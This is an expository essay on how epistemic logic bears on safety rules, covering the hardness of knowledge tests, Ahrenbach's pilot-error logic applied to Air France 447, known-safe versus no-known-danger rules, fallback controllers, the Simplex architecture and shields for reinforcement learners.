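Agents that have to act simultaneously need common knowledge of the preconditions, which makes the test even harder. Moses and Tuttle's *Programming Simultaneous Actions Using Common Knowledge* (1988) studthe case of processors that work in synchronised rounds and may fail. Earlier protocols for such tasks always performed as poorly as in their worst case, even when nothing went wrong. Moses and Tuttle gave a method for turning a task description into a knowledge-based program that acts as soon as the necessary facts are common knowledge. The resulting protocols are optimal in all runs, meaning that for every input and pattern of failures, they act at least as early as any other correct protocol could.

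The processors then have to carry out the test, and the amount of computation this takes depends on how they can fail. Moses and Tuttle found efficient tests that work under several kinds of failure. But in the general omissions model, where a faulty processor may fail to send or receive messages, they proved that testing for common knowledge is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Therefore, no optimal protocol for such a task can be efficient unless P = NP.

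The simpler question of which processors are known to be faulty shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose that a message from processor 1 to processor 2 goes missing. If processors can fail only when sending, processor 1 is faulty, and we can find all the processors known to be faulty by listing the senders of missing messages. In the general omissions model, processors can also fail when receiving, so either processor could be faulty. Now suppose that messages are missing between 1 and 2, between 2 and 3, and between 1 and 3. One faulty processor could not have caused all three losses, so at least two of these processors are faulty. If the system can have at most two faulty processors, every processor other than these three must be working correctly.

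When many messages are missing, deciding whether a small group of processors could account for all of them is the vertex cover problem. Given a network of points joined by lines, the problem is to decide whether a given number of points is enough to touch every line. Richard Karp showed in 1972 that it is NP-complete.

In simultaneous consensus, all the processors must decide on the same value at once. For two decades, the best known optimal protocol for this task in this model needed computations from PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. PSPACE contains NP and is probably much larger. Moses closed the gap in *Optimum Simultaneous Consensus for General Omissions Is Equivalent to an NP Oracle* (2009), with a protocol that needs only polynomial time and a constant number of questions per round to an NP oracle, an imaginary subroutine that answers any question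 in NP in a single step.

Processors must run the hard test to act at the earliest possible moment. They can avoid it by always waiting as long as the worst case requires, but then they will often act later than they need to. This may be a good tradeoff for a safety rule, as long as waiting is itself safe.

### What hardness means in late 2026

Hardness for NP or coNP means that no polynomial-time algorithm can carry out the general propositional test correctly on every input, but only if P ≠ NP. Nobody has settled whether that is true. In his blog post *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, November 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow still counts it among the problems that AI has not solved.

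P ≠ NP does not determine how slow the test has to be. Many theorists relied on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which the formula is a list of conditions that each involve three variables. The hypothesis is that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn), where n is the number of variables.

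OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as a polynomial multiplied by

> 2^O(n · log log n / √(log n))

The exponent still grows with n, but it eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave a second refutation. An internal Claude model had found the paper's core algorithm on 16 October without human input. Both results have proofs in the proof checker Lean, and both algorithms count the solutions. An agent could apply either one to its own information combined with the statement that an action is unsafe. If the count is zero, the agent knows the action is safe.

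The hypothesis therefore no longer supports arguments that a knowledge test must take exponential time, though their conclusions may still be true, as Fortnow points out. The new algorithm also does not improve on existing results for some other NP problems, including the travelling salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The same could be true of a knowledge test whose translation into 3-SAT is long.

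In practice, the refutation has not made the test faster. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts that no version of it will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, a method that practical SAT solvers use. When assigning values to some of the variables leads to a contradiction, such a solver records the reason and avoids the same mistake elsewhere in the search.

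Hardness results also concern the worst case. If P ≠ NP, every fast algorithm fails on some inputs, but those inputs may be rare. In Minesweeper, for example, a player can work out most moves from a few neighbouring squares. The theorems also describe what happens as problems grow without limit, whereas a particular plant has a fixed number of pumps and valves. An engineer can therefore measure how long the test takes on realistic cases. That measurement is less reassuring if an opponent can choose the cases, or if faults that make the plant dangerous also make the reasoning harder.

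A rule for a machine should state the condition that the machine will compute, so "Go only if your move is compatible with every move on the list" is a better instruction for a car than "go only if you know that it is safe". To show that the rule is safe, an engineer has to prove only that whenever the condition is true, the car knows it is safe to go. Efficiency also requires a proof of the converse, that the condition is true whenever the car knows it is safe to go. Otherwise the car may wait when it could have gone. Both proofs have to cover the programs of all the other cars, and the engineer has to repeat them when any of those programs changes, because a change in what one car does can change what another car knows.

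## Where safety arguments rely on deductive closure, in models of pilot error

The logic of knowledge can also be used to infer from a dangerous action what the person who took it did not know. Seth Ahrenbach and Alwyn Goodloe developed Agent Safety Logic to analyse aircraft accidents in this way. In *Reasoning About Safety-Critical Information Flow Between Pilot and Computer* (2018), Ahrenbach extended it to Dynamic Agent Safety Logic, which also models how actions change the world, and checked its main result in Coq, a program that verifies proofs. Ahrenbach wants a flight computer to infer from a pilot's inputs which instrument readings the pilot has missed, and to draw attention to them.

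The inference from a pilot's unsafe action to the specific information he lacked relies on deductive closure at one step. Without that step, we can infer only that he was wrong about the action.

### The axioms

Let Bφ stand for "the pilot believes φ". Ahrenbach defines belief in the same way as K, as truth in every world that fits what the pilot believes, except that the actual world need not be one of them. Each action a also has a safety precondition, pre(a), which an engineer takes from the flight manual. The action is safe only if pre(a) is true. In slightly simplified notation, the axioms that matter here are:

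| Axiom | In words |
|---|---|
| Kφ → φ | Whatever the pilot knows is true. |
| Kφ → Bφ | The pilot believes whatever he knows. |
| Bφ → ¬B¬φ | The pilot never believes both a statement and its negation. |
| Bφ → BKφ | If the pilot believes something, he believes that he knows it. |
| Bφ → KBφ | If the pilot believes something, he knows that he believes it. |
| does(a) → B safe(a) | The pilot acts only if he believes the action is safe. |

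The last axiom is the known-safe rule with belief in place of knowledge. Since beliefs can be false, a pilot who always obeys it can still crash. Under Ahrenbach's own, stronger version, a pilot who takes an action with some result believes that he is safely taking an action with that result. Read literally, this means that a pilot whose climb ends in a stall believed beforehand that he would stall safely. The accident analysis needs only the weaker version in the table.

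Ahrenbach drops both introspection principles for knowledge, arguing that earlier logics made assumptions "too strong for realistic human agents". The original Agent Safety Logic dropped only negative introspection, according to *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, a report for NASA by Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018) that rebuilt the logic in another proof checker, PVS.

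Both versions keep closure. Ahrenbach's Coq code includes closure under implication for both knowledge and belief, and a necessitation rule, under which the pilot knows and believes everything the logic can prove. So a pilot in this logic may be unaware of his own ignorance, but he never misses a logical consequence of what he knows or believes.

Negative introspection had to go for another reason too. Suppose a pilot believes φ. He then believes that he knows φ, so he cannot know that he does not know it. With negative introspection, anyone who did not know φ would know that he did not, so this pilot must know φ after all. Alves and colleagues point out that belief and knowledge would then be the same thing, and no pilot could ever believe anything false. They blame the axiom Bφ → BKφ, which they find far from obvious. (The same axiom causes trouble for systems that have to decide whether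 to trust their own reasoning.)

### From an unsafe action to unnoticed ignorance

Suppose a pilot performs an action whose safety precondition is false. Ahrenbach's main result then follows in seven steps.

| Step | Statement | Reason | Uses closure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | does(a) and ¬pre(a) | This is what happened. | No |
| 2 | ¬K pre(a) | Nobody knows a falsehood. | No |
| 3 | B safe(a) | The pilot acts only if he believes the action is safe. | No |
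| 4 | B pre(a) | The precondition follows from the action's being safe. | **Yes** |
| 5 | BK pre(a) | Believing implies believing that one knows. | No |
| 6 | ¬B¬K pre(a) | The pilot has no directly contradictory beliefs. | No |
| 7 | ¬K¬K pre(a) | He would believe it if he knew it. | No |

Steps 2 and 7 imply that the pilot does not know that the precondition is true, and does not know that he does not know it.

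Step 4 assumes that the pilot knows the safety conditions of every action by heart and applies them every time he acts. The first assumption comes from necessitation. The precondition is part of the definition of a safe action, so the logic can prove safe(a) → pre(a), and the pilot therefore believes this implication. The second comes from closure under implication, which takes him from believing that an action is safe to believing that its precondition is true.

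If the precondition has several parts, the argument needs closure again to get from believing all of them together to believing each one. Ahrenbach uses closure this way for Copa Airlines flight 201, which crashed in Panama in 1992. Faulty wiring made the captain's attitude indicator show a bank to the left, so he rolled the aircraft hard to the right and it went into a steep dive. A backup indicator was working correctly. Since the captain believed the roll was safe, the logic implies that he believed the backup indicator also showed a left bank, but he may have formed no belief about the backup indicator.

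### Air France 447

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigation authority (BEA), describes the sequence. At 2:10:05, the speed indications became incorrect, probably because ice crystals had blocked the Pitot probes, which measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls changed from normal to alternate mode. The copilots lost control of the flight path, and the aircraft entered a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to provide enough lift. It was still stalled when it hit the sea at 2:14:28.

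Ahrenbach models the pilot's first hard nose-up command. The aircraft has protections against stalling in its normal mode, Normal Law, but loses some of them in Alternate Law 2. The Coq code below encodes the situation and the safety precondition.

| | Situation at 2:10 | Required for a hard nose-up command |
|---|---|---|
| Flight control mode | Alternate Law 2 | Normal Law |
| Left airspeed indicator | very slow | cruising speed |
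| Middle (backup) airspeed indicator | very slow | cruising speed |
| Right airspeed indicator | cruising speed (assumed, as there was no recording) | cruising speed |

The pilot gave the command even though its precondition was false, so the seven steps imply that he did not know the precondition and was unaware of not knowing it. Coq accepts the proofs of this theorem and of a general version for any pilot, input and set of readings.

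The code treats the whole right-hand column as a single statement, so the theorem concerns all four requirements together. Ahrenbach's explanation of the accident is more specific. He argues that the pilot must have believed the aircraft was in Normal Law, since nothing else would explain the commands. Deriving this belief from the theorem requires splitting the statement into its parts and assuming that the pilot believed each of them. But the same reasoning implies that he believed all three airspeed indicators showed cruising speed, when two of them showed a very low speed. That could be true of a pilot who had not looked at them. The logic rules out a pilot who saw the low readings and pulled up without considering what they meant, although this could also have happened.

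### Does telling the pilot restore awareness?

Ahrenbach goes on to define two properties that a cockpit could be designed to have:

- Safety negative introspection, ¬pre(a) → K¬K pre(a): whenever the precondition is false, the pilot knows that he does not know it to be true.
- Unsafety delivery, ¬pre(a) → K¬pre(a): whenever the precondition is false, the pilot knows that it is false.

Ahrenbach proves that unsafety delivery guarantees safety negative introspection, so informing pilots of the danger also makes them aware of their ignorance. With φ for the precondition, the proof runs:

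1. The pilot knows ¬φ.
2. He therefore believes ¬φ.
3. He knows that he believes ¬φ. Ahrenbach attributes this step to closure, but closure alone is not enough. The axiom Bφ → KBφ supplies it.
4. He knows that he does not know ¬¬φ, because believing ¬φ rules out knowing its negation. **This uses closure**, since the pilot has to draw the conclusion himself.
5. He knows that he does not know φ. **This uses closure again**, to replace ¬¬φ with the equivalent φ.

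A shorter proof shows the dependence on closure more clearly. Nobody knows a falsehood, so ¬φ → ¬Kφ is a theorem, and by necessitation the pilot knows it. If he also knows ¬φ, by closure he knows ¬Kφ.

The converse fails. Suppose the pilot cannot distinguish a world where the precondition is true from one where it is false. In the second world, he knows that he does not know the precondition is true, but he does not know that it is false.

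Ahrenbach also derives K¬pre(a) → ¬does(a), so a pilot who knows that the precondition of action a is false does not take it. This is a form of the no-known-danger rule, and combined with unsafety delivery it implies that pilots never take unsafe actions. But the derivation depends on step 4 of the main proof, where a pilot who acts believes the precondition and so cannot know that it is false.

### The argument without closure

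Now drop closure and necessitation, and let the remaining axioms describe the pilot's explicit knowledge and beliefs. Suppose that he explicitly knows two things:

- The aircraft is in Alternate Law 2.
- In Alternate Law 2, a hard nose-up command is unsafe.

Suppose the pilot also believes that a hard nose-up command is safe, and gives one. His beliefs cannot all be true, but none of them is the direct negation of another, so the remaining axioms allow them. Closure would rule them out, because he would then conclude that the command was unsafe and could not also believe that it was safe. Without it, he can have all the relevant information and still give the command.

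The same command could therefore come from pilots with different problems. One pilot might not know the mode. Another might know the mode but not what it does to the stall protections, and a third might know both but not have put them together. Ahrenbach's logic allows only the first pilot, because necessitation excludes ignorance of the rule and closure excludes the failure to apply it. Alves and colleagues consider it moot whether the Air France pilot was unaware of the alternate mode or of its effect.

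Asiana flight 214, which crashed at San Francisco in 2013, is a clearer example. On Ahrenbach's account, the captain disconnected the autopilot and pulled back the thrust, which turned off an autothrottle protection. It then follows in Ahrenbach's logic that the captain believed the protection was on. He presumably knew what he had just done with the controls, so he either didn't know how the system worked or didn't work out what followed from it.

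Part of the main result holds without deductive closure. If safe(a) replaces pre(a) in the seven steps, step 4 is no longer needed. The action is not safe, so the pilot does not know that it is safe. But he believes that it is safe, so he believes that he knows this, and therefore he does not know that he lacks this knowledge. This argument does not cover the mode or the instruments.

Deductive closure would be harmless if K and B stood for implicit knowledge and belief, but then the axiom that pilots act only if they believe the action is safe would lose its plausibility. The axiom is plausible because people act on conclusions they have reached. A conclusion that a pilot has not reached does not explain why he pulled up, and would not have stopped him from doing so.

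Alves and colleagues also doubt the diagnosis, for other reasons. On Air India flight 855, the captain's attitude indicator wrongly showed a right bank, and he banked steeply left. From the same axioms, they prove that he had a false belief about the instruments, and they find this a more natural explanation than unawareness of his own ignorance. Their proof still uses closure to get from his action to that belief. Alves and colleagues say that in two other accidents Ahrenbach and Goodloe analysed, Birgenair 301 and Aeroperu 603, the pilots knew their instruments were faulty but could not fly safely without them. I think this is a serious problem for the axiom about action too, because a pilot in the air has to act even when no option seems safe.

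The version rebuilt by Alves and colleagues also shows how easily an audit can miss closure. PVS lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, but closure is not in the list for the Air India result. Alves and colleagues did not include it as an axiom because it follows from the possible-worlds definitions of K and B. Checking only the listed axioms would therefore not prompt an engineer to consider whether pilots draw all the consequences of their beliefs.

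As an alternative, they model the pilot's beliefs as separate variables in a simple simulation of the aircraft and pilot. The pilot can notice that the autopilot has disconnected and still believe that the stall protection is on. The only constraint is that he must believe exactly one of "protected" and "unprotected". A model checker then searches for a route to a stall and finds one in four steps:

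1. The Pitot probes become blocked, which disconnects the autopilot and disables the stall protection.
2. The pilot notices that the autopilot is off, and the instruments disagree.
3. Still believing that the protection is on, he pulls back on the stick.
4. The aircraft stalls.

This model has no general theory of belief, and the paper calls it a trivialised version of the accident. But it can represent a pilot who notices a fact and fails to infer what follows from it.

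### What the investigators found

The official account includes failures to draw conclusions as well as missing information. The BEA lists among the causes that the crew did not connect the loss of airspeed indications with the appropriate procedure. The crew also did not recognise that the aircraft was approaching a stall, and never diagnosed the stall itself.

The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, a summary of the investigation. The pilots mentioned neither the warning nor the buffeting that accompanies the approach to a stall. Their silence is compatible with two explanations. They may have heard the warning and not acted on this strong evidence of a stall, or stress or other alarms may have kept them from taking it in, so that information available in the cockpit never became part of what they explicitly knew.

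Other findings point to gaps in what the crew had been taught or shown. AVweb reports that the copilots had no training in flying manually at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings. Ahrenbach cites the investigators' criticism that the cockpit did not clearly display safety-critical information as support for the logic's diagnosis. The criticism supports the view that the pilot lacked information, but the 54 seconds of warnings are harder to explain that way. The Coq model cannot help decide between the explanations because it covers only the start of the emergency and has no statement for the stall warning.

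### A controller whose beliefs are closed

Deductive closure does less harm in a proof about how a controller's actions affect the world. In *Dynamic Doxastic Differential Dynamic Logic for Belief-Aware Cyber-Physical Systems*, Martins, Platzer and Leite (2019) developed a logic for machines that act on possibly false beliefs while quantities such as altitude change continuously. They use it to verify a simplified aircraft controller that climbs or descends at one unit of height per unit of time and reconsiders at least once every T units of time. The altimeter reading, r, is less than ε above the true altitude. The controller descends only if it believes that r − T − ε > 0, and otherwise climbs. They prove that an aircraft that starts above the ground stays above it, however many times the controller repeats this cycle.

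The beliefs in this logic are closed, and the proof uses this:

1. The controller believes that h > r − ε, from the limit on the altimeter's error.
2. When it descends, it believes that r > T + ε.
3. It therefore believes that h > T. **This uses closure.**
4. The true altitude is the same in every world the controller considers possible, so h > T is actually true.

The aircraft loses at most T units of height before the next decision, so it cannot reach the ground.

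The proof only has to establish a fact about the altitude, so the controller itself never has to reach the conclusion in step 3, just as the one-line valve program never had to represent pressure. The controller only has to make the comparison that allows it to descend, and if it fails to make that comparison, it climbs. In the pilot logic, by contrast, the conclusion that closure provides is supposed to explain what the pilot did, so it matters whether he reached it.

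### Warnings about the action

Ahrenbach proposes a monitor that responds to an unsafe input by dimming less important displays until the pilot corrects the input. This could help a pilot who has not noticed the mode, but it would do little to help one who has read "Alternate Law 2" and not worked out that he must no longer pull up hard.

A warning about the action itself does not depend on closure. If the pilot comes to know explicitly that pulling up is unsafe, he believes it is unsafe and so cannot believe it is safe. By the axiom about action, he does not pull up. He still has to take in and accept the warning, but he doesn't have to infer anything further. "Do not pull up hard: stall protection is off" is therefore a better warning than the name of the mode. Alves and colleagues likewise suggest that automation should correct the false belief at its source or challenge the action directly.

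Written rules for pilots, like those for the cars at the intersection, should name the conditions to check, which here are that the display shows Normal Law and that all three airspeeds agree. Reviewers of a safety argument should look for each step from "the agent believes the action is safe" to "the agent believes this particular condition is met", and ask for evidence that the agent makes that inference in practice. For a pilot, that evidence could come from simulator sessions in which the instruments fail without warning.

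## How rules fail when the reasoner misses a consequence

Simulator sessions can show that pilots usually draw a particular inference, but nobody can test every inference an agent will need. Safety rule writers should therefore assume that the agent will sometimes miss one. Under the known-safe rule, a sound reasoner that misses a consequence refuses an action it could have taken, whereas under the no-known-danger rule it may take an action that does harm.

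### A hundred proposed actions

In an invented example, an agent has to decide on 100 proposed actions, of which 80 are safe. Its information implies that 70 are safe and 15 are unsafe. It leaves the other 15 open, and 10 of those are in fact safe. An ideal reasoner would derive everything the information implies. This agent is sound but incomplete, and derives only that 50 actions are safe and 5 are unsafe.

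| Rule | Reasoner | Actions permitted | Harmful actions permitted | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-safe | ideal | 70 | 0 | 10 |
| Known-safe | limited | 50 | 0 | 30 |
| No-known-danger | ideal | 85 | 5 | 0 |
| No-known-danger | limited | 95 | 15 | 0 |

Under the known-safe rule, the agent's missed conclusions lead it to permit 20 fewer actions but cause no harm. Under the no-known-danger rule, the agent overlooks 10 of the 15 dangers implied by its information, so it permits 10 more harmful actions than an ideal reasoner would.

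The errors go in the same directions for any sound reasoner. If it derives that an action is safe, the action is safe, so the known-safe rule never lets a harmful one through. The no-known-danger rule permits everything that the reasoner has not derived to be unsafe, so the fewer conclusions it reaches, the more it permits. An agent that derived nothing at all would permit none of the 100 actions under the known-safe rule and all of them under the other. (All this assumes that the agent's information is true.)

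The no-known-danger rule has the advantage of refusing none of the 80 safe actions. If every safe action brings the same benefit, the known-safe rule is better for this agent only if the harm from a harmful action is more than twice that benefit. That condition very likely holds in a chemical plant, but perhaps not in a program that suggests spelling corrections.

Computer security adopted the cautious wording long ago. Massacci's *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle* reports that E. Glaser suggested in 1965 that systems should base access on permission rather than exclusion. One argument for this is that people notice the resulting mistakes sooner. A faulty mechanism for granting permission tends to refuse access, so users complain, whereas a faulty mechanism for excluding people tends to let someone in, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

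### Having to prove danger

The evening before the space shuttle Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, recommended against launching below 53°F. They feared that cold would stop the rubber O-rings from sealing the boosters' joints in time. NASA officials objected, Thiokol's managers reversed the recommendation, and Challenger broke up shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven.

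Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that they had been expected to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe", the reverse of the usual requirement. Boisjoly had no data to quantify the concern. Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that a proof that all the seals would fail would have been wrong, because five of them held. In The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger*, Brian Russell, then a program manager at Thiokol, says it is impossible to prove that a launch is unsafe, because that would require showing that it will fail. The engineers were saying only that the risk had increased significantly.

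The engineers mainly lacked data, and more reasoning would not have supplied it. But the no-known-danger rule permits a launch whether they are missing a measurement or a deduction. The rule's effect also depends on how it defines "unsafe". If the word means "certain to fail", almost nobody can ever prove it. If it means "more likely to fail than on earlier flights", the engineers had at least some evidence, because soot had leaked past the seals on a cold flight a year before.

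### Looking for danger and finding none

For an ideal reasoner, "safety is known" and "no unsafe possibility remains" are equivalent, because K requires the action to be safe in every world consistent with the agent's information. Such a reasoner can therefore prove that an action is safe by searching for a possible world where it is unsafe and finding none.

A limited reasoner can only report on the reasoning it has done. If the reasoner is sound, deriving that an action is safe still guarantees that it is, but looking for danger and finding none guarantees safety only if the search covered every possible world.

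If the controller in the earlier two-pump example lacks the information that the pressure is low whenever pump 2 is running, four worlds remain. In one of them, pump 2 is running alone and the pressure is high. If the controller looks for danger only in the worlds where pump 1 is running, it checks two worlds, finds low pressure in both, and reports that it has found no danger. The report is true, but the valve may not be safe to open.

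Assuming that a critical system is safe because nothing indicates otherwise is the same mistake. Today called it "the most dangerous of safety delusions" in an article about the 2003 loss of the shuttle Columbia. When an agent reports that a search found nothing, it should at least state which possibilities the search covered. Even then, the report will leave out any danger that the agent has no concept of.

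### Asking for help

A third kind of rule requires the agent to ask for help when it knows that it does not know whether an action is safe. Suppose the agent in the invented example otherwise follows the no-known-danger rule. An ideal reasoner with negative introspection would permit the 70 actions it knows to be safe, refuse the 15 it knows to be unsafe, and ask about the 15 whose safety it cannot determine from its information. No harmful action would then go ahead without someone else reviewing it.

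The limited agent has reached no conclusion about 45 actions, and it asks about all 45 if it notices all these gaps. If it notices none of them, it asks no questions and permits 95 actions, 15 of which do harm, just as it would without the instruction to ask. A supervisor who receives no questions can't tell whether the agent knew all the answers or, like Ahrenbach's pilots, was unaware of its ignorance.

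To avoid this problem, the rule should read "ask whenever you have derived neither that the action is safe nor that it is unsafe". An agent can check this condition by looking through its list of conclusions, whereas knowing that its information leaves the action's safety open may require a search through many possible worlds. Under this rule, the supervisor receives all 45 questions, including 30 that a better reasoner could have answered without help.

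The rule also should not require the agent to prove that it needs help. After foam struck Columbia's left wing during launch, engineers wanted the Department of Defense to take images of the damage. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how a manager told them the shuttle program would seek images only if there was a "mandatory need". The engineers could not cite one because they needed the images to find out how bad the damage was. NASA never obtained the images, and Columbia broke up on re-entry.

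### Permissions that more thinking can withdraw

The no-known-danger rule permits an action only while the danger is not known, so a permission can lapse when the reasoner works out a consequence of what she already knows. Suppose a dispatcher may send a repair crew to a power line unless she knows that the line is live. At nine o'clock she doesn't know this, so she sends the crew. At five past nine she works out from the switching log, which was on her desk all along, that the line is live. The rule no longer permits what she has already done, although neither the line nor her information has changed.

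In the invented example, a reasoner that became ideal would gain 20 permissions under the known-safe rule and lose 10 under the no-known-danger rule. An agent that wants to act therefore has a reason to keep thinking under the known-safe rule and to stop early under the no-known-danger rule.

New information has similar effects. If it is true and the situation stays the same, it only rules out worlds, so an action that was safe in all of them remains known to be safe. A known-safe permission can lapse if the situation changes, or if the agent learns that something it relied on was false, such as a reading from a broken gauge. A no-known-danger permission can lapse even if everything the agent believed was true. (This is a different problem from the failure of monotonicity in knowledge-based programs, where a change in the possible starting states changes what the program does.)

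A rule that looks like the known-safe rule can also contain a "not known" condition. Suppose a worker may cut a pipe only if he has derived that it is empty. If he must also treat a pipe as empty unless he knows that it contains gas, he can derive that it is empty from his own ignorance. Databases often work the same way, counting a statement as false if they do not imply it. Raymond Reiter named this practice the closed-world assumption in 1978. It works well for a railway timetable, because the railway lists all its trains. It works for a list of gas pipes only if somebody keeps the list complete and the worker looks up every entry that matters.

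A reviewer should therefore trace each claim that something is "known to be safe" back to its premises and look for defaults of this kind. A "not known" condition does little harm if it only triggers caution, as in "if you have not derived that the pipe is empty, do not cut it". If the worker later derives that the pipe is empty, he has only lost time.

### Contradictory beliefs

Suppose one gauge shows low pressure, another shows high pressure, and a controller records both readings as facts. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction:

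1. The pressure is low.
2. So either the pressure is low or opening the valve is safe.
3. The pressure is not low.
4. So opening the valve is safe.

The same steps would prove any other action safe. No possible world fits both readings, so every statement is trivially true in all the worlds that fit both.

Whatever an agent knows is true, so its knowledge cannot be contradictory, but its beliefs can contradict each other unless the model includes an axiom that rules this out, as Ahrenbach's does. An agent that derived every consequence of contradictory beliefs would conclude that every action is both safe and unsafe. The known-safe rule, normally the more cautious of the two, would then permit every action, including dangerous ones, while the no-known-danger rule would permit none.

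Missing consequences helps the reasoner here. The controller that can use only modus ponens cannot take step 2, because it cannot add an "or". It may still conclude from the low reading that opening the valve is safe, but the contradiction does not affect its conclusions about actions unrelated to pressure. Levesque's logic of explicit belief likewise allows an agent to believe a statement and its negation without believing everything else. In 1977, Nuel Belnap proposed a logic with this property for computers that receive information from several sources. Belnap's logic allows a statement to be marked true, false, both or neither.

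Limited deduction doesn't protect the valve, because the conclusion about it depends directly on the disputed reading. So the rule should also require the agent to refuse an action and report the conflict if it finds a contradiction among the premises it used. But an incomplete reasoner can miss contradictions too, so this check should only supplement the requirement to derive that the action is safe.

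### When refusing is dangerous

Refusing can also do harm, beyond the missed opportunities described so far. Massacci argues that "deny by default" made sense when the purpose of a computer system was to provide information, because a user who asked for more access and was refused was no worse off than before. When software controls physical things, a refusal may leave them out of control.

In one of Massacci's examples, attackers overloaded the internet connection of a heating system in the Finnish city of Lappeenranta. The heaters kept rebooting in failed attempts to restore the connection, until the buildings had no heating. In another, the pilots of an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX tried in March 2019 to override anti-stall software that was acting on data from faulty sensors. They could not regain control, and the aircraft crashed.

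The known-safe rule does not specify what the agent should do in such cases. If waiting counts as an action, the agent may wait only if it knows that waiting is safe, so an agent that has derived nothing about its options cannot comply. Otherwise, the rule always permits waiting, even when waiting is fatal. The zeros in the table are also too favourable to the known-safe rule, since they leave out any harm done by the 30 refusals.

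The usual solution is to require that the agent always has a fallback action that somebody has already shown to be safe:

> Take an action only if you have derived that nothing unsafe will happen during it and that the fallback will still be safe afterwards. Otherwise, take the fallback now.

A sound reasoner that follows this rule always has a safe option. The designer proves that the fallback is safe at the start. The agent does something else only after deriving that the fallback will still be safe afterwards. If it cannot derive this in time, it takes the fallback while that is still safe. The fallback must be an action that stays safe once begun, such as stopping and remaining stopped. A poor reasoner will use the fallback more often than necessary, but its missed deductions will not leave it without a safe option.

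### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* applies this idea to control systems. As Crenshaw (2008) describes it, the paper's Simplex architecture switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have verified Bubble Sort, which is simple and slow, but cannot verify a faster, more complicated program. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not change, add or delete any, and then check whether the result is in order. If the result is out of order or late, they use Bubble Sort instead. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, and would be even if a person did the sorting in its place.

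A steering command seldom allows such a direct check. In Simplex, a monitor instead checks whether the simple controller could still recover after the command, and rejects the command if there is any doubt. Otherwise the command goes through, even if nobody has shown that it is good. The knowledge test therefore applies only to the simple controller, which engineers can analyse in advance.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its normal flight control software is complex, but the aircraft also has a secondary controller based on the Boeing 747's, which had been in use for over 25 years. When the normal software is in control, the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

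*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the safe controller only has to maintain or recover safety, not do the same job as the advanced controller. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that the safe controller often just halts the system, and that engineers have to design the switching rule separately for each use.

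The advanced controller's freedom depends on how much engineers have proved about the backup. A backup's region of attraction is the set of states from which it brings the system back under control. If engineers can certify only part of this region, the monitor rejects some commands from which the backup would have recovered. This is the known-safe rule's usual error, but here the incomplete reasoning is the engineers'. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) reduce this error for mobile robots by calculating the region for current conditions while the robot is running, and by letting the robot switch among several backups.

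### Shields for learned controllers

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trying actions and collecting rewards, so it will try actions that nobody has shown to be safe. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) put a second program, called a shield, between the learner and the world. They compute the shield in advance by treating control as a game against the environment. A state is winning if the controller can stay safe from then on, whatever the environment does. The shield permits an action only if every possible result is a winning state, so a car heading for a cliff has to brake while it still has room to stop.

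Their main example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and 1 to 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. Once opened or closed, the valve must stay that way for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres, enough to fill the tank from 94. At 95 litres, a controller that checked only one second ahead would detect no danger in opening the valve, and would then be unable to close it in time.

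Every winning state has at least one action that leads to another winning state, so this shield never runs out of permitted actions. It also forbids no action unnecessarily, given its model of the tank. It can do both because a computer solved the whole game beforehand, and the game has only 602 states.

If the tank behaves in a way that the model rules out, perhaps because of a leak, the shield's guarantee no longer holds. Alshiekh and colleagues count such cases as won, because a shield only has to work in environments that fit its model. In their construction, the system then enters a "paradise state" in which it can no longer lose, so the shield permits every action, much as a contradiction lets a reasoner derive every statement. Designers should make such a shield switch to the fallback, or at least raise an alarm, when observations contradict the model.

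Another approach is to plan for a range of models instead of relying on one. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) use data to estimate a range for each unknown probability. They prove that their shield permits exactly those ways of acting that keep the chance of a violation below a set limit for every combination of probabilities within those ranges. Each combination resembles a possible world in possible-worlds knowledge, except that the true probabilities lie within the ranges only with high confidence. As more data come in, the ranges narrow and the shield permits more. In their experiments, shields that used a single best estimate of each probability sometimes violated the safety requirement.

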